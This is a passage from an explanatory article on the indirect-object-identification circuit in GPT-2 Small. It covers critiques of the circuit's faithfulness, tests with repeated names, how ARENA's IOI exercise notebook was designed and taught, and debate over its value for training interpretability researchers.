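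These figures are far below 87%, partly because the faithfulness test is more lenient. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its connections but tested it by its heads, so any two heads left on can interact, even if the circuit doesn't include a connection between them. The score also depends on the replacement values. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues scored the 26 heads at 0.956 under mean ablation, on a scale where 1 matches the full model, but at 0.644 when they used activations from individual ABC prompts instead of averages.

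A circuit can also match the model on average while disagreeing with it on individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues found that, under mean ablation, the circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. When GPT-2 Small wrongly prefers "John", the circuit usually prefers "Mary". The model makes so few errors on this task that they hardly affect the average.

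They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit raised its agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Much of the cause of the model's mistakes therefore lies in attention heads that the circuit leaves out, or in positions where the circuit switches off its own heads.

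Later work supports the list of heads more strongly than the list of connections. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, searched automatically for complete paths from the input to the logits. Their method starts at the logits and extends a path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold. To measure that effect, it removes what the first component sends to the second, recomputes the second, and passes only the resulting change to the next component, continuing to the output. The search recovered 97.5% of the published circuit's components but only 47.6% of its connections. They attribute the lower figure to the much larger number of possible connections. Neither percentage would fall if the search also returned extra components.

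Other researchers now use the list as an answer key. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, runs six automated methods on GPT-2 Small and compares their top heads with the published classes. This is a reasonable check that the software works, but a method would score lower for finding the heads responsible for the model's errors.

### Sentences that repeat both names

The three-step algorithm discards every repeated name, so it has no answer if "Mary" also occurs twice. Wang and colleagues used this to construct sentences that should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day," between the opening and the final clause. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model predicted the subject over the indirect object 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%,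 so the added length did not cause the errors.

A later test posted on the forum LessWrong found a much smaller effect. Its prompts put the second "Mary" inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park", and the controls used a neutral name such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the logit difference averaged 0.23 lower with the repeated name. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one sentence.

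The second "Mary" is the subject of her own sentence in the paper's examples, while in "Mary Park" the name is part of a place name. The Duplicate Token Heads still responded to the repeat, attending from the second "Mary" to the first with an average weight of about 0.55. But the S-Inhibition Heads kept attending mostly to S2, whereas Wang and colleagues saw them attend to the second "Mary" as well. This difference could explain why one kind of repeat hurts performance more than the other, but the LessWrong test included no patching, so the explanation is untested. Either way, detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it, and the model usually answers correctly where the three-step algorithm gives no answer.

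Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. In their DoubleIO prompts both names occur twice, and in TripleIO the indirect object occurs three times. The circuit still favoured the right name, but partly because of how the knockouts work. The knockouts leave the duplicate-detecting heads active at S2 but replace their outputs with averages at the extra "Mary", so the circuit detects only "John" as a repeat. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking. When they searched for the circuit again using the new prompts, they found all the original heads, with additional connections between them.

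## How the exercises were made and how they train researchers

Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and co-wrote *Copy Suppression*, built the IOI notebook. He first heard about the circuit in a talk at MLAB, an earlier bootcamp on machine learning for alignment, and explained it to participants at a spin-off in Boston in early 2023. He had Nanda's demo to start from when he began writing exercises. He advises other course writers to begin with something similar, ideally a self-contained notebook with visible output, and to reuse existing code where they can.

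McDougall did most of the replication on which the exercises were later based in one weekend, working on nothing else. He put text cells between the code, and when something confused him, he worked it out and wrote himself an explanation. He later polished these notes into the text that learners read. He also kept nearly all the code inside heavily commented functions, which made it easier to see which pieces could become exercises.

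### Turning a replication into exercises

McDougall uses his own experience of the replication to judge what learners need. He divides and orders the exercises by asking which ideas he needed for each piece of code, and he tries to test one idea at a time. He often turns the places where he got stuck into hints. Each section should start with learning objectives, usually three to six, and end with a satisfying result such as a plot, because passing an automated test is not very rewarding.

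The path patching exercises took the most thought to design. McDougall had written many variants of path patching, some of them complicated, and made the simplest one, patching from a component to the final residual stream, the first exercise. Patching to a receiver inside the model requires an extra run and a choice between queries, keys and values. A beginner who started there and got a wrong heatmap would struggle to tell which of several possible mistakes had caused it.

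He also wants a subject to be an active area of research, teach both theory and coding, and not need much compute. He decided against exercises on what he calls causal tracing, partly because students would have to carefully execute an exact algorithm and might not find it satisfying. He mentions Redwood Research's work on a model that classifies brackets, so he probably meant causal scrubbing, the stricter test on which the IOI circuit did badly. Choosing exercises for satisfying results can easily exclude tests that would cast doubt on those results.

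### ARENA as a programme

The eighth run of ARENA took place from 25 May to 26 June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared by many AI safety researchers. The first week, on neural network fundamentals, was optional. The following weeks covered transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations of language models, and a final project. Participants attend a lecture in the morning, then program in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. An algorithm uses their daily feedback to choose partners they work well with.

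ARENA's report on this run lists 571 applications and gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished, and 12 of those held or were working towards a doctorate. Applicants take a coding test and an interview, and ARENA does not consider itself an entry-level programme. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) announced a grant of £817,200 to support the programme.

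The IOI exercises are part of the five-day interpretability week, which also covers ten other topics, including superposition, linear probes and sparse autoencoders. ARENA's guide to an earlier version of the chapter required only the first two exercise sets, on building a transformer and an introduction to interpretability, so IOI was optional. The guide "weakly" recommended choosing one of three other sets, and suggested IOI for people who like experiments.

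The survey results for interpretability were lower in the eighth run than in the seventh, which ARENA held in January and February 2026.

| Measure | Seventh run | Eighth run |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in interpretability, before and after | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits, before and after | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Chose interpretability as their favourite part | 15 | 9 |
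| Estimated time to learn the week's content alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

Confidence scores are averages out of 10. Between the two runs, ARENA added exercises on probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs to a week that was already full. In the eighth run, several participants found the pace more intense than in other weeks, and some said they got only about halfway through the material. But this group also included more academics from outside AI safety, so it is unclear from the surveys whether the new material caused the drop.

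These figures measure the programme as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of the IOI notebook. Even the question about identifying circuits follows a week that also covers induction heads and attribution graphs. The scores are participants' ratings of their own confidence. A better test of the notebook would give people an unfamiliar behaviour and check whether they could find the heads responsible for it, but ARENA's reports include no such test.

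The career figures are even weaker evidence about the notebook. At the end of the eighth run, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the programme began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later and one did not intend to. In its call for applications to the seventh run, ARENA (2025) listed alumni at research training programmes such as MATS, at the evaluation organisations Apollo Research and METR, and at the UK's AI Security Institute.

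### Recent changes to the notebook and its library

When ARENA reorganised its curriculum in 2026, it split its material on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The exercises that use sparse autoencoders to find circuits now follow IOI in a section called "Circuits", along with exercises on attribution graphs, which trace influence from the input tokens through such features to the output on a single prompt. Learners who finish the IOI notebook can go straight on to these newer methods, which use smaller units than attention heads.

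ARENA has moved its exercises to a new website. The old pages still work, but ARENA no longer updates them, so an old link may lead to an outdated copy.

The change most likely to cause wrong numbers is in TransformerLens. Unlike the older loading function, `TransformerBridge` doesn't fold layer norm into the model's other matrices by default. Without that step, direct logit attribution gives the wrong contributions, even though the model's logit difference is still right.

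The fix in TransformerLens' migration guide is to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model. If a learner forgets, the attribution score of the complete final residual stream will no longer match the logits. The result of zeroing head 9.9 may also shift a little, because the old loader moved a constant part of each head's values to where the ablation doesn't remove it.

Old notebooks will eventually stop running. Larson (2026), the library's main maintainer, says in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the maintainers intend to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version and may also remove the old hook names. Larson recommends using the new names in new code.

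### How other courses use the circuit

The independent twelve-week course has changed how much of the notebook it requires. According to its home page, *ARENA in 12 weeks*, learners work through ARENA's chapters at their own pace, reading an explanation and then doing a core set of exercises each week. In an earlier version, *The IOI circuit & activation patching* placed the notebook in week 9, with its first three parts as core work.

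The later version moves the notebook to week 5 and requires only the setup and activation patching. Learners run or skim the supplied code from the logit attribution part, because the patching exercises need it, but they can skip that part's exercises. In arena-in-12-weeks, learners stop before path patching unless they want optional work. Everything required runs on a T4, a graphics card that Google's Colab service sometimes offers for free. If it runs out of memory, learners should use fewer prompts at a time before changing anything else about the experiment.

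Learners doing the shorter version finish with a short report that contains one heatmap, one result for attention heads, and the clean, corrupted and patched scores. The report must also give one reason why the result might not hold more broadly, such as that all the prompts change the same name in the same position. This makes up for some of what the shorter version leaves out, because someone who has replicated all 26 heads may never have had to write down what the result depends on.

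Northeastern University's *Week 8* makes IOI its main case study and assigns Wang and colleagues' paper as required reading, but its coding exercises use automated tools for finding circuits. In class, students look for a circuit that processes puns. They spend 15 minutes writing a hypothesis from their earlier experiments, 25 minutes ranking heads with a gradient-based method, and 20 minutes testing the top five with patching and ablation. They then discuss whether a small circuit processes puns or the work is spread over many components.

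Students can't look up the answer for puns, so this exercise is closer to research than the IOI notebook, but it gives them much less practice in working out a mechanism. The course page also gets one detail of IOI wrong. According to the page, earlier heads change the keys so that the Name Movers attend to the right name, but in Wang and colleagues' account, the S-Inhibition Heads change the Name Movers' queries. A learner who has done the path patching exercises would probably notice the error, because they have had to write code that chooses the queries as receivers.

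### The case for and against IOI as a training problem

The main advantage of IOI is that beginners can check their work against a known circuit. If their sweep misses head 9.9, they know to look at the code. A sweep that finds nothing on a new task is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a bug, a poor choice of prompts or a model that spreads the computation across many components.

Using the same problem for all the methods lets learners see where each one falls short on a task they already understand. GPT-2 Small is small enough that they can repeat an experiment many times in an afternoon.

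Researchers still use the IOI task. The MIB benchmark (2025) compares interpretability methods on four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic, which were chosen because other researchers had studied them extensively. One of its two tracks tests how well methods find circuits. Attribution methods and methods that train a mask to decide which parts of the model to keep performed best on that track. Someone who has found the IOI circuit by hand is well prepared to understand what these automated methods are meant to find.

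But knowing the answer also removes much of the difficulty of research. The notebook supplies the behaviour, the prompts, the corruption and the score, and learners know which heads they should find. Nanda says that researchers often spend more than half of a project trying to work out what is going on. The notebook gives little practice in this, and a learner who stops debugging as soon as head 9.9 appears in the results may get into the bad habit of stopping at the expected result. Later tests also cast doubt on part of the known answer.

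Wang and colleagues themselves call this way of choosing tasks "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Many behaviours that matter for safety have no short algorithm like the one for IOI. A learner who has seen only IOI may expect a few classes of attention heads to explain every behaviour.

GPT-2 Small's age adds to this problem. The IOI methods explain how a model chooses one token in a single pass. Today's leading models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Nanda thinks many existing techniques need rethinking as a result. In one newer approach, researchers delete a sentence from the model's reasoning and regenerate it to see whether the answer changes. This requires no knowledge of attention heads. A participant in ARENA's eighth run asked whether the course should spend less time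 on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities.

Nanda's view of circuit work has changed. In 2025 he wrote that the dream of completely reverse-engineering a model seems "basically doomed", because models combine some understandable structure with a very long tail of minor heuristics. He now favours more pragmatic projects, such as studying models that researchers have given a hidden goal. IOI is therefore a weaker choice than it was in 2023 by McDougall's first criterion, that a subject should be an active area of research. It has lost much less of its value as a way to learn patching, which is useful in many kinds of projects.

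As of September 2025, Nanda told beginners that the first three sections of ARENA's introduction to interpretability were essential and that the IOI notebook was "recommended" because it teaches activation patching. He considered activation patching essential and thought learners should be able to code it themselves, but he considered direct logit attribution only nice to have. He advised newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on small research projects lasting one to five days each.

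One critic of ARENA goes further and argues that most participants would gain more from four research sprints of a week each. A member of ARENA's staff replied that he would expect sprints to work better if people had already done the exercises, but that people generally struggle to get through them alone. Participants' comments give this some support; one said the programme helped mainly by providing structure and motivation, more than by speeding up learning. The president of the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, defending a two-week bootcamp based on the same material, accepted that a minority of ARENA's notebooks provide most of its value.

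Nobody in this debate has compared learners who did the IOI notebook with similar learners who skipped it. On the available evidence, the setup and activation patching parts are the most likely to be worth the time, and a few days are enough for them. Path patching and the full replication make more sense for someone who plans to study circuits or needs to judge other people's claims about them.
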